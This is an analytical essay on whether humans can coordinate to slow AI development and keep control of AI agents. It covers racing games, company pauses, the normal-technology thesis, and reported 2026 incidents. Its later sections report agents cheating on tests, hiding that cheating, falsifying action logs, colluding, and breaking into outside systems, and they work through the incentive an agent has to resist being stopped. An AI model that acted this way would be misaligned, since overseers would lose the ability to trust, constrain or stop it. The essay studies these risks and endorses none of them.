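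Public doubt has so far affected where companies build data centers, how soon they can connect them to the grid and perhaps who pays for the power lines. New York will also get more information about the most powerful models. But a developer that publishes its plans and reports its accidents may still train any model it wants. To change that, a government would have to regulate training itself, for example by limiting the computing power a company may use to train a single model, as some critics of the industry propose. Such a limit would be harder to enforce than a halt to building a nuclear reactor. AI Impacts observes that anyone can recognize a nuclear plant under construction, but a data center training an AI model may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. If only Texas adopted the limit, a company could also avoid it by renting computers in another state, such as Oklahoma.

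## Whether rivals can hold back together

A state that limits AI training on its own may just lose the business to its neighbors. A company or country that slows down alone runs the same risk with its competitors. The assurance that people control the course of technology therefore holds only if enough of the people who decide can act together to change the result.

### Why competitors adopt what they dislike

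The historian Lynn White Jr. wrote in 1962 that a new device "merely opens a door" and compels nobody to enter. Allan Dafoe's answer, as he told 80,000 Hours, is that technology opens the door and military and economic competition forces people through it. His theory, military-economic adaptationism, goes like this:

1. A new technology appears, and every group is free to use it or ignore it.
2. One group uses it in a way that makes the group richer or stronger.
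3. That group starts to win customers, territory or influence from the others.
4. The others either adopt the technology or keep losing ground.
5. In the end nearly everyone still in the contest uses it, including people who never wanted it.

A hospital that would rather pay nurses to rank its patients might still buy a ranking tool after a nearby hospital uses one to cut costs and wins the insurers' contracts.

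Governments and companies imagine what a rival could do to them with a new technology, and most adopt it before that happens. Dafoe compares this to aviation, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel to find bad designs without crashing a plane. This would explain how competition can shape technology through decades without a war. It also makes the theory hard to test, because a government that arms itself out of fear looks much like one whose leaders admire weapons. Dafoe grants that ideology could also explain the same behavior.

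Competition also leaves people some room to choose. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, pointed out that Britain doesn't plan its cities around the fear that France might invade. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined, but he thinks the prospect of falling behind an adversary can still move politicians to act.

### Japan's time-limited choice

Dafoe's main example is Japan. In his account, the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had lost the skill. Historians dispute that the skill was lost, but Japanese weapons did fall far behind Western ones.

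In July 1853, Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy sailed into the bay below Edo, now Tokyo, with four warships, two of them steamers that could move against the wind. He had orders to open Japan to trade, and he said he would come back for an answer. According to Dafoe, when the Japanese asked whether he would bring his ships again, he said he would bring more. He did, and in 1854 the shogun's government signed a treaty opening two ports. Opponents overthrew that government within 15 years, and the new rulers copied Western industry and armies so quickly that Japan defeated Russia in 1905.

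Japan chose its own course for two centuries, but only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Wiblin added that the sea gave Japan time that a kingdom on the Asian steppe wouldn't have had.

Britain had already beaten China in a war by 1842, so Chinese officials had an even earlier warning. Yet Japan succeeded in modernizing its state while China failed, and in 1895 Japan defeated China. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, argue that states differ in their ability to adopt practices that work elsewhere. China suffered for not adapting, as Dafoe's theory predicts, but competition couldn't make it adapt. The theory is therefore better at predicting what most surviving countries will end up with than what a particular government will do.

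Japan in 1853 also had no chance of persuading the Western powers that neither side should build steam warships. But in 1922, Japan and four other naval powers signed a treaty in Washington to limit their battleships, and they scrapped dozens of ships to comply. Battleships take years to build and are hard to hide, so each navy could see roughly what the others were doing. The countries soon competed over cruisers instead, because the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not the number. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. Still, the five powers together avoided an all-out race to build battleships for about 14 years.

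### Two laboratories

A simple game shows why such agreements are hard to reach. Suppose two AI laboratories each decide whether to hold back or race. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for a laboratory, counting profit, safety and anything else it cares about.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3 each | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | 2 each |

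Laboratory A gets one more point by racing than by holding back, whatever laboratory B does. If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although they could both have had 3 by holding back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a laboratory that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing.

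Now suppose that racing alone is also dangerous for the racer, because a laboratory in a hurry might lose control of its model or let someone steal it. This danger lowers the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2.5. If B holds back, A now does better by holding back too, since 3 is more than 2.5. If B races, A should still race, since 2 is more than 1. Mutual restraint is now stable, meaning that neither laboratory gains by abandoning it alone, but a race between them is still stable too.

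What A should do depends on how likely it thinks B is to hold back. Call that probability *p*. On average:

- holding back gives A 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), which is 1 + 2*p*
- racing gives A 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which is 2 + 0.5*p*

Holding back is better if 1.5*p* is greater than 1, so *p* has to be more than two-thirds. At 70 percent, A expects 2.4 from holding back and 2.35 from racing. At 60 percent, it expects 2.2 from holding back and 2.3 from racing. Two laboratories that both understand the danger and prefer restraint can therefore end up racing if each thinks the other is only 60 percent likely to hold back.

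### What checking adds

A laboratory's promise to hold back does little to convince rivals that it will, since a laboratory that planned to race would make the same promise. It helps much more if rivals can check whether the laboratory is holding back.

Suppose the laboratories play the original game, in which a lone racer gets 4, once a month for a year. Each holds back until it notices that the other is racing, and then races for the rest of the year. If both hold back all year, each gets 3 a month, or 36 in all. A laboratory that cheats gets 4 a month until its rival notices and 2 a month afterward. Its total is 26 if the rival notices after one month, 36 if it notices after six, and 42 if it notices after nine. Cheating therefore raises a laboratory's total only if it can hide the racing for more than six months.

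The threat of retaliation works only while the cheat has something left to lose. In the last month nobody can retaliate, so racing is again the better choice. A laboratory that expects its next model to win the race for good would similarly have little reason to fear what its rivals do afterward.

A government can change these payoffs by fining laboratories that race. Suppose the fine is 2 points and inspectors catch 60 percent of offenders, so a racer loses 1.2 points on average. Racing alone then brings 2.8 instead of 4, and racing against another racer brings 0.8 instead of 2. Holding back is now better whatever the other laboratory does. But if inspectors catch only 40 percent, the same fine takes away an average of 0.8 points, and racing is better again.

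Training runs are harder for inspectors to spot than battleships, and laboratories don't want rivals to learn their methods. Dafoe suggests that AI could help with a similar problem in bargaining. Each side would put an AI delegate into a sealed system, which would reveal only a proposed deal or that there was none. An inspector might work the same way, reporting only whether a laboratory had kept to a limit. This is speculative, and both sides would have to trust the system. Dafoe and Wiblin discuss how a developer can plant a hidden trigger that completely changes a model's behavior.

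### Six firms instead of two

A pact is harder to keep with more members. If each firm has a 10 percent chance of breaking it, and the firms decide independently, the chance that at least one does so rises quickly:

| Firms in the pact | Chance that at least one breaks it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 19% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 6 | 47% |
| 10 | 65% |

If each of six firms has a 90 percent chance of keeping the pact, the chance that all six keep it is 0.9 to the sixth power, or 53 percent. To reduce the risk of a breach to 10 percent, each firm's risk would have to be below 2 percent.

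Suppose also that a single racer does as much damage as B did in the game. With one rival that is 90 percent reliable, a firm should hold back, because 90 percent is well above two-thirds. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them hold back is 59 percent, so the firm should race. It would still race if all five were sincere, as long as it couldn't tell that they were.

In reality, firms don't decide independently. If one firm breaks an agreement to hold back, the others have a reason to break it too. A law that applies to everyone makes them all more likely to comply. A breach matters less if the firm responsible is far behind its rivals.

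The payoffs are invented. They cover only the laboratories' interests, so an outcome worth 3 to each laboratory could still be bad for a patient who waits longer for a new drug. They also leave out that real companies choose how much to slow down and for how long, and that a company with a comfortable lead can slow down at less risk than one that is behind.

The assumption that danger hurts only a lone racer is also odd, because two laboratories racing each other should be in at least as much danger. If racing together brought each laboratory 1.5 instead of 2, a laboratory would need to be only 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing the same. But a laboratory that holds back while its rival races isn't safe from a disaster the rival causes, so its payoff of 1 may be too high.

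### Companies that paused alone

In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The old promise could have left Anthropic with a payoff of 1 while a rival got 4, so a company in the game that distrusts its rivals has strong reason to drop such a promise. Dropping it also gave Anthropic's rivals less reason to expect restraint from Anthropic.

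Yet Anthropic did hold back a model that month. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches blog post critical of the company, cites a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company withheld its Mythos model from February to June. He thought this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." If so, a company's formal promises are a poor way to predict what it will do.

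After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and put off its largest planned training run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after a model bypassed its safeguards and got onto the internet without permission, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models. The company said this hurt its competitive position, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* The same month, Reuters reported that OpenAI was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do.

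These pauses count against the idea that competition always keeps a laboratory from pausing. They are weaker evidence about whether rivals can hold back together, because OpenAI had reasons to stop that had nothing to do with its rivals' plans. A company whose agents break into other people's computers may face lawsuits and lose customers, so OpenAI might well have paused even without any rivals.

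Anthropic's latest delay is a better test, because Amodei says no incident prompted it. On November 30 he announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up almost half of it.

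UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports, however, that smaller research projects are continuing during the pause and will make up for some of the lost time. Anthropic has also moved dozens of engineers from making its models more capable to working on safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see pretraining begin. The company had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in the stock market listing prospectus it filed on October 26. A false statement there would be legally risky, so even this critic believes that Anthropic delayed something. But Anthropic alone will decide when it is ready to start. A rival trying to judge whether Anthropic will hold back can learn something from the prospectus, but the essay adds little.

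Amodei also hopes to change other companies by example, a strategy he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this effect but objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and so pushing others to race too. He thinks Anthropic could set the same example from second place.

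Unlike a promise, recruiting gives rivals a reason of their own to behave well. It probably works best for practices that require little sacrifice, and there is no good evidence yet that it would lead a company to give up months of progress.

### Agreement in September

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had also said by June that it would slow down if every rival did the same. Such an offer is sensible when mutual restraint is stable, because it protects the company from holding back alone. The company also gives up nothing if a single rival refuses. A letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July, but signing a letter also requires giving up very little.

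On September 12, Amodei published an essay asking AI companies, including his own, to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed a slower pace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, agreed with Amodei. Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

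Public statements can make rivals a little more confident in one another, because a chief executive who openly breaks his word looks bad. But the companies didn't agree on a speed, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, ten days later. The promise about evaluators may matter more, because someone with an employee's access could tell whether a training run had started on the date the company gave.

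Others saw no need for a joint slowdown. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg implied this, although Meta had delayed a model of its own. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also disagreed with Amodei and Altman. Nvidia sells the chips that train AI models, so fewer new models would mean fewer orders.

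Nvidia and Meta signed the White House accord of September 29, along with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. It is voluntary and has no legal force. It also doesn't require the companies to hold back, since a company could keep to these terms and still develop AI as fast as it liked. The auditors could become useful if the companies or Congress later agree on a limit that needs checking.

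### Why the companies want a law

AI companies that want to slow down together may not be legally free to arrange it themselves. UA.News points out that a joint slowdown by competitors could count as a cartel, and that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such a slowdown would be legal.

There is some reason to suspect the companies' motives. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that slowing down would help them financially, because each new generation of models costs much more than the last. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026) likewise asks whether they want safety or a "strategic retreat." If Albergotti is right, mutual restraint is worth more to the companies than the 3 points in the game, and they would find an agreement easier to keep. The public might be safer, but it might also pay more for AI.

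Amodei thinks that only a law can make every company comply. He wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much stronger model to improve its successors. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days on its own, and only before research that would make future models more capable. The difference between 14 days and 60 is roughly what one would expect from the game, because a company can wait longer without falling behind if its rivals have to wait too. Business Standard reports that OpenAI also wants common standards, so that companies that take longer to test their systems don't lose out to faster ones.

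Inspectors would need something to measure. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, propose a cap on how far AI may exceed human abilities, to be raised as safeguards improve. OpenAI suggests measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts the next piece of a text. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. UA.News adds that OpenAI doesn't say what should happen to a company that breaks the rules. In the game, a cap without a penalty would leave racing as attractive as before.

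President Trump is unlikely to impose the penalty. According to CBS News, he said in September that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes." His refusal makes a federal limit very unlikely for now, but it is an ordinary political decision that a later president could reverse, so it is poor evidence that nobody can slow AI down.

### China

American law affects Chinese laboratories only indirectly, for example through limits on the chips they can buy. Amodei says American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, the United States could delay its own development by about a year at most before losing the lead.

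Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project thinks this is far too little. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which probably requires a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable." He says that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI can bring great benefits, and he believes it can be built safely.

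Much of this disagreement is about how long the extra safety work will take. If a year is enough, the United States could do the work within its lead, without its rivals agreeing to slow down. If it takes ten years, the lead Amodei describes would be far too short. Neither of them can show how long it will take.

In the game, Lifland's pause has the United States give up something China can see, to make China think the United States is more likely to hold back. That is more convincing than a promise, but China might use the time to catch up.

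Dafoe gives a reason to keep trying to coordinate even if the technical work goes badly. Suppose researchers only partly succeed in making AI do what people intend, so that it is trustworthy only up to a certain level of ability. Countries that could coordinate would use it up to that level and stop. Without coordination, even perfectly obedient AI might end badly for them, because each country would direct its systems against the others.

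The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports on the dialogue that followed Trump's September summit with Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The two governments also planned a channel for AI incidents. Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what anyone may build, and in December Lifland was still calling for a deal that would.

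Talks of this kind have sometimes led to larger agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June 1963, and that August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each country could detect most such tests from a distance. They left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on inspections, and both went on testing underground for more than 25 years. Even bitter rivals can evidently hold back together, but it helps a great deal if each can see what the other is doing.

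### Believing that nobody will stop

A laboratory that expects its rivals to race has a reason to race, and its racing gives them the same reason. In the game where danger lowers the lone racer's payoff to 2.5, different beliefs about the other laboratory are enough to change the outcome. If each laboratory thinks the other is 90 percent likely to hold back, both hold back and get 3. If each thinks the other is only 50 percent likely to hold back, both race and get 2, and both will feel that the outcome proved them right.

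The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, whom Zachary quotes in Technology and Society, write that technology may not drive history, but that influential people believe it does and that their belief has real consequences.

But if a lone racer gets 4, both laboratories race even when each is certain that the other will hold back. So the argument that talk of inevitability drives the AI race works only if the laboratories would rather hold back together than win alone. The statements of September 12 suggest that some of their leaders would, although a leader who wanted to win alone might have said the same.

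Zachary's example of a warning that set off a race is the letter Albert Einstein signed in August 1939 to tell President Roosevelt that scientists might soon be able to build an extremely powerful bomb, and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from Czechoslovak mines. The warning eventually led to the Manhattan Project, which set out to build the bomb before Germany did. Germany never made a sustained effort to build one, and American investigators found strong evidence of this in late 1944. The project continued, and Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left it for reasons of conscience.

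Roosevelt couldn't have known in 1939 whether Germany would build an atomic bomb, and it was reasonable to prepare for the worst when the alternative might have been losing a war. But the United States spent years racing a country that was barely trying to build one, and didn't stop when it found out. Better information would have had to come much earlier to make a difference.

Governments now describe AI in ways that could encourage a similar race. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) cites research by Bareis and Katzenbach, who found that policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany all presented AI as inevitable and disruptive. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such stories reinforce themselves, because investments require returns and promises create pressure to deliver. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude from their own analysis of three manifestos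 that such stories also narrow the range of policies governments consider. Documents alone can't show how much the stories matter, because a government may call AI inevitable to justify spending it had already decided on.

Amodei's statement that a pause is infeasible could intensify the race, since a competitor who reads it has reason to expect Anthropic to keep going. But saying the opposite without believing it would do no good, because a laboratory that trusted him and held back alone would get the lowest payoff in the game.

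Evidence of what companies do would be more useful to their rivals than the companies' own statements. Anthropic says it will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its security by January. If independent evaluators inside the company confirmed when pretraining began, other laboratories would no longer have to take Anthropic's word for it.

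## Whether the reassurance holds for systems that act on their own

An agreement between AI companies restrains the people who run them, so it works only if the companies' AI systems do what those people decide. The reassurance assumes they do, because its last premise is that technology makes no decisions of its own that affect its course.

Earlier technologies easily satisfied that premise, since a power loom never chose what to weave next. Some writers, such as the American critic Lewis Mumford, still described technology as if it had a will. Mumford wrote of "the Machine" that people merely served. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours how the constructivists answered such writers: if you look closely at any decision about technology, you find only people making it. That answer was good for looms and bicycles but is weaker for AI agents, because a record of what happened may now include steps that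 no person took.

### What counts as acting

Here, a system acts on its own when it, rather than a person, chooses the steps toward a goal. An agent that shops for a dishwasher part does this because its user chose the goal but not the shop, whereas a thermostat doesn't because its designer fixed what it would do at each temperature. The agent may also pursue smaller goals along the way, such as getting past a login page, that the user never thought about and might have forbidden.

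None of this requires consciousness. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, by the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), describes an early example. Some checkers programs kept a record of past games and adjusted how much weight they gave to each feature of the board. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them. These programs presumably weren't conscious, but their programmers hadn't chosen the winning moves.

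A checkers program can only move pieces, so its choices don't threaten the premise that people control the course of technology. An agent's choices could, either because it does things in the outside world that the people responsible for it don't want and can't stop, or because it helps determine what the next AI system is like.

### A machine that finishes first

Wiener wanted to refute the idea that people can always interfere with a machine because people made it. He granted that we can probably understand any machine's behavior sooner or later. But if the machine works much faster than we do, we may understand what it is doing only after it has finished. He compared this to a driver who sees a wall but reacts only after the car has hit it.

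He also pointed out that people need information as well as a working switch. Patients with locomotor ataxia can have healthy muscles and still be unable to stand, because their bodies don't tell them what position they are in. Wiener thought the owner of a fast machine could likewise be able to turn it off but unaware that it was time to. In the terms Sterz and colleagues use for human oversight, such an owner has causal power but lacks epistemic access.

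Suppose an agent takes a step every two seconds and its supervisor checks on it once an hour. The agent will take 1,800 steps between checks. The supervisor could approve every step instead, but if each approval takes 30 seconds, the work will take 16 times as long. That delay will be expensive for a company whose rivals don't require approval.

Wiener also worried that a machine might pursue a goal exactly as people had described it, even if they had described it badly. A machine that learned to fight from a war game might win on points and destroy the country if the game's scoring left out something the country cared about.

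### Why a system might avoid being stopped

An agent can have a reason to avoid interruption even if nobody gave it one. Suppose its training has led it to choose plans as if a finished task were worth 10 points and an unfinished one nothing. If there is a 20 percent chance that someone will stop it, the task is worth 8 points on average. Preventing the interruption would raise that to 10. This holds even if the agent doesn't fear death, because being stopped is one way of failing to finish.

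Training can change the calculation by making interference with the stop count as a loss of 5 points, so that the agent does worse by interfering. But if the agent learns to expect that loss only when someone catches it, and the chance of that is 30 percent, the average loss is 1.5 points and the agent still does better by interfering.

A developer could reward an agent as much for being stopped as for finishing its task, so that it would gain nothing by preventing a stop. But the developer would have to set the reward correctly, because an agent that got more for being stopped than for finishing would do better to provoke someone into stopping it.

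The computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues have proposed a different solution: building systems that are unsure what people want. Suppose a plan has an 80 percent chance of doing 10 points of good and a 20 percent chance of doing 20 points of harm, and a person will stop it only if it is harmful. The agent can expect 8 points if it leaves its off switch alone and 4 if it disables the switch. An agent that counts the person's good as its own therefore has a reason to let itself be stopped, as long as it trusts the person's judgment more than its own.

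These calculations describe an incentive but don't show how a real agent will behave. Developers don't write point values into today's models, so they have to test what the models have learned.

### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), two of the scholars who object to predicting people's lives, give the strongest defense of the reassurance. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI is a tool that people can and should control, and they reject the view that it is like a separate species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so they don't use the word to mean unimportant. They use the phrase to describe today's AI, to predict the foreseeable future, and to recommend how people should treat AI.

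They base their prediction on how technologies spread. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the same work, Narayanan divides the process into invention, innovation, early adoption and adaptation. A language model is an invention, and a code editor built on it is an innovation. People then have to start using the editor, and organizations have to change how they work, which usually takes much longer. That delay would give people time to notice problems. Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products made from it are useful.

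Narayanan and Kapoor also deny that controlling AI requires outwitting a superior mind. Wiener had argued that a slave can't be both completely intelligent and completely obedient, and that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But a bank controls employees who are cleverer than its managers by limiting what each can do alone. It requires two signatures for large payments, keeps records and sends in auditors. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend similar measures for AI, such as monitoring, automatic cutoffs and giving a system only the access its job requires. A hospital could let an agent reorder the waiting list but give it no access to prescriptions, and even a very intelligent agent couldn't change a prescription as long as the restriction held.

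An update to *AI as Normal Technology* points readers to a companion guide that Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025. The guide presents their thesis more as a claim about where AI's effects arise than as a forecast of how large they will be. They hold that benefits and risks appear when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it, so people have many chances to intervene. They have kept the thesis as AI has improved. Kapoor was due to discuss it at a podcast recording announced in Authors Alliance's *Future Knowledge live recording* (2026), and a book is forthcoming.

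Critics have mostly disputed the inference that slow adoption will make AI easy to control. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI can differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first, and calls it "deeply wrong" to think that controlling AI will take no technical breakthroughs. Its author, the blogger oliviahelens, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about how much work will change by 2035. It is reasonable to judge the two claims separately, because the speed of office adoption depends on the offices, while a developer's ability to control its most capable agents depends on the agents and on the developer's security.

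A review in Jotwell, where legal scholars discuss one another's work, notes that the essay's argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Readers could easily take the essay as an argument against regulating AI at all.

Some events of 2026 support Narayanan and Kapoor by showing that a government can have considerable control over a model's deployment. Lawfare reports that in June the Trump administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw public access to its most advanced models, and that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July were running in a test inside OpenAI, so a hold on public release wouldn't have stopped them. They did their damage during development, which carries no risk according to the companion guide's thesis.

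Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that anyone who runs an agent on a connected computer has in effect deployed it, and that better security would have prevented the attack. That may well be true, but it means that the public's many chances to intervene can come too late, because they begin only when a product leaves the laboratory.

### What agents did in 2026

The fullest independent account of the Hugging Face attack comes from two employees of METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, both AI safety organizations. According to Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July to test their hacking skills and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

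Many of them had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, so they looked for another way to pass. Greenblatt (2026) writes in a summary of the investigation that within four hours they had a cheat that would work for every task. They then spent days trying to hide the cheating, because they expected the scoring software to check how they had got their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never built such a check, so the simple cheat would have worked.

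The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. When OpenAI disclosed its role, it said its models had broken in to cheat on the test, according to Fortune's *OpenAI* (2026). Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly sought information about how the scoring worked, more than the answers. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined it anyway. This resembles Wiener's war game on a small scale, since the agents pursued points in a way that defeated the purpose of the test.

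One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, and during its active periods it accounted for about a tenth of all assignments on the message board. Some agents also took part in experiments that could ruin their own scores but might help the other agents. The simple calculation about avoiding interruption assumes that each agent cares only about its own task, so it would not have predicted this. Agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their actions, and about 7 percent of the records that the investigators evaluated contained successful small falsifications. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, but the same falsifications could mislead a person who relied on those records to decide when to stop the agents.

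The agents' reasoning included lines such as "We've found other agents!" Hugging Face had to repair its servers whether or not the agents felt anything when they wrote this.

The investigation had limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which could remove non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. Platformer notes that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail. The public therefore knows this much partly because the company cooperated.

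There have been other cases. Anadolu Agency reported in July that three of Anthropic's models had broken into the systems of three real organizations during misconfigured tests going back to April. *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily* (Cross, 2026), a secondary report, describes a similar escape by one of Google's Gemini models and reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents. ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI* describes an OpenAI agent that hacked an Australian national healthcare database while doing research, and reports that monitoring and controls were lacking in every documented case.

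The problem could get worse as models improve. A more capable model may understand its instructions better, but it may also be better at finding ways around them.

### Why isolation is hard with many agents

A test environment can be nearly secure and still fail when many agents are inside it. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a half-percent chance of finding a gap. If they work separately, about six will find one, and the chance that none of them does is only about 0.2 percent. If the agents can also share what they find, all 1,200 can use a gap that one of them discovers.

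Electricity can also escape through a fault and start a fire. But AI agents can look for other faults and tell others where they are, which is the best reason to doubt that AI is a normal technology where control is concerned. Control isn't hopeless, because a developer can run fewer agents, give them less access and watch them more closely. But the developer has to find nearly every gap, because agents can escape through a single one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that, with current systems, laboratories can't guarantee that agents will stay inside their tests, and that researchers don't expect better security alone to solve the problem.

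### Unauthorized action and lasting loss of control

At a conference in November, Russell described the July attack as a "significant loss of control". He said that the agents had also come back and taken over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. A United Nations scientific panel defines loss of control as when people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The July agents fit part of that definition, since OpenAI failed to constrain them. It is harder to say whether OpenAI could have stopped them, because it didn't know about the attack for days.

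The dates support Wiener's warning. The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI detected unusual activity on July 19 and disclosed its role on July 21, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. July 11 was a Saturday, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists among its improvements an alarm that reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

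Wijk and colleagues report that the attack's activity died down after many of the agents' runs ended on July 12, and they don't know why so many ended then. OpenAI didn't end the attack by noticing it, so the fact that it stopped is poor evidence that anyone was in control. California sued OpenAI on November 16, accusing it of missing the attack and ignoring earlier warnings, according to Centrum.cz's Czech report *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*. The state alleges about 17,600 hostile actions in two and a half days, or roughly five a minute, and says OpenAI's own investigation found at least 80 cases of agents exceeding their limits. OpenAI disputes the accusations, and no court has ruled on them.

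People can lose control for a week and then regain it. The table separates that from a loss that lasts.

| What happens | What people can still do | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries something forbidden and a monitor blocks it | Correct the agent before it does harm | Steps blocked by Anthropic's monitoring |
| An agent does something forbidden and people find out later | Shut it down, repair the damage, change the rules | Hugging Face |
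| An agent keeps going after people try to stop it | Perhaps very little | None of the incidents described here |

A lasting loss of control would probably require agents that could run on computers their developers can't reach and had some reason to keep running. The July agents were pursuing a test score, so they had little reason to continue once the test was over. Amodei fears that this protection is temporary. He wrote in September that in 6 to 12 months, a similar swarm could take over the entire internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers. Amodei knows the models well, but no incident so far has come close to what he forecasts.

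The incidents have also made people quick to blame AI. When computer failures hit Microsoft, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and the Federal Aviation Administration in November, the US homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible. IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced the failures to ordinary causes, including a router installation and a software bug.

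The July attack on Hugging Face is a difficult case for the reassurance that people control the course of technology. People at OpenAI decided to build the agents, launch them and rely on their isolation, so people were responsible for the attack. But no person decided to attack Hugging Face. The attack affected AI's course mainly through people's reactions, such as OpenAI's decision to pause some training. It therefore weakens the premise that technology makes no decisions of its own that affect its course, but the premise is not yet clearly false.

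### AI that helps build AI

The premise that people control the course of technology is less likely to hold if AI systems take over the research that produces their successors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic accepts that AI that can build its own successor might raise the risk of people losing control. An error in one model's aims could then carry over into the next, with fewer people in a position to notice it.

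In September, Anthropic published an estimate of how much of its research and development work AI does, using a scale from AL0, where people do everything, to AL5, where AI does everything. At AL4, AI "leads," completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of the work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. None of the work had reached AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so an outside check would be valuable.

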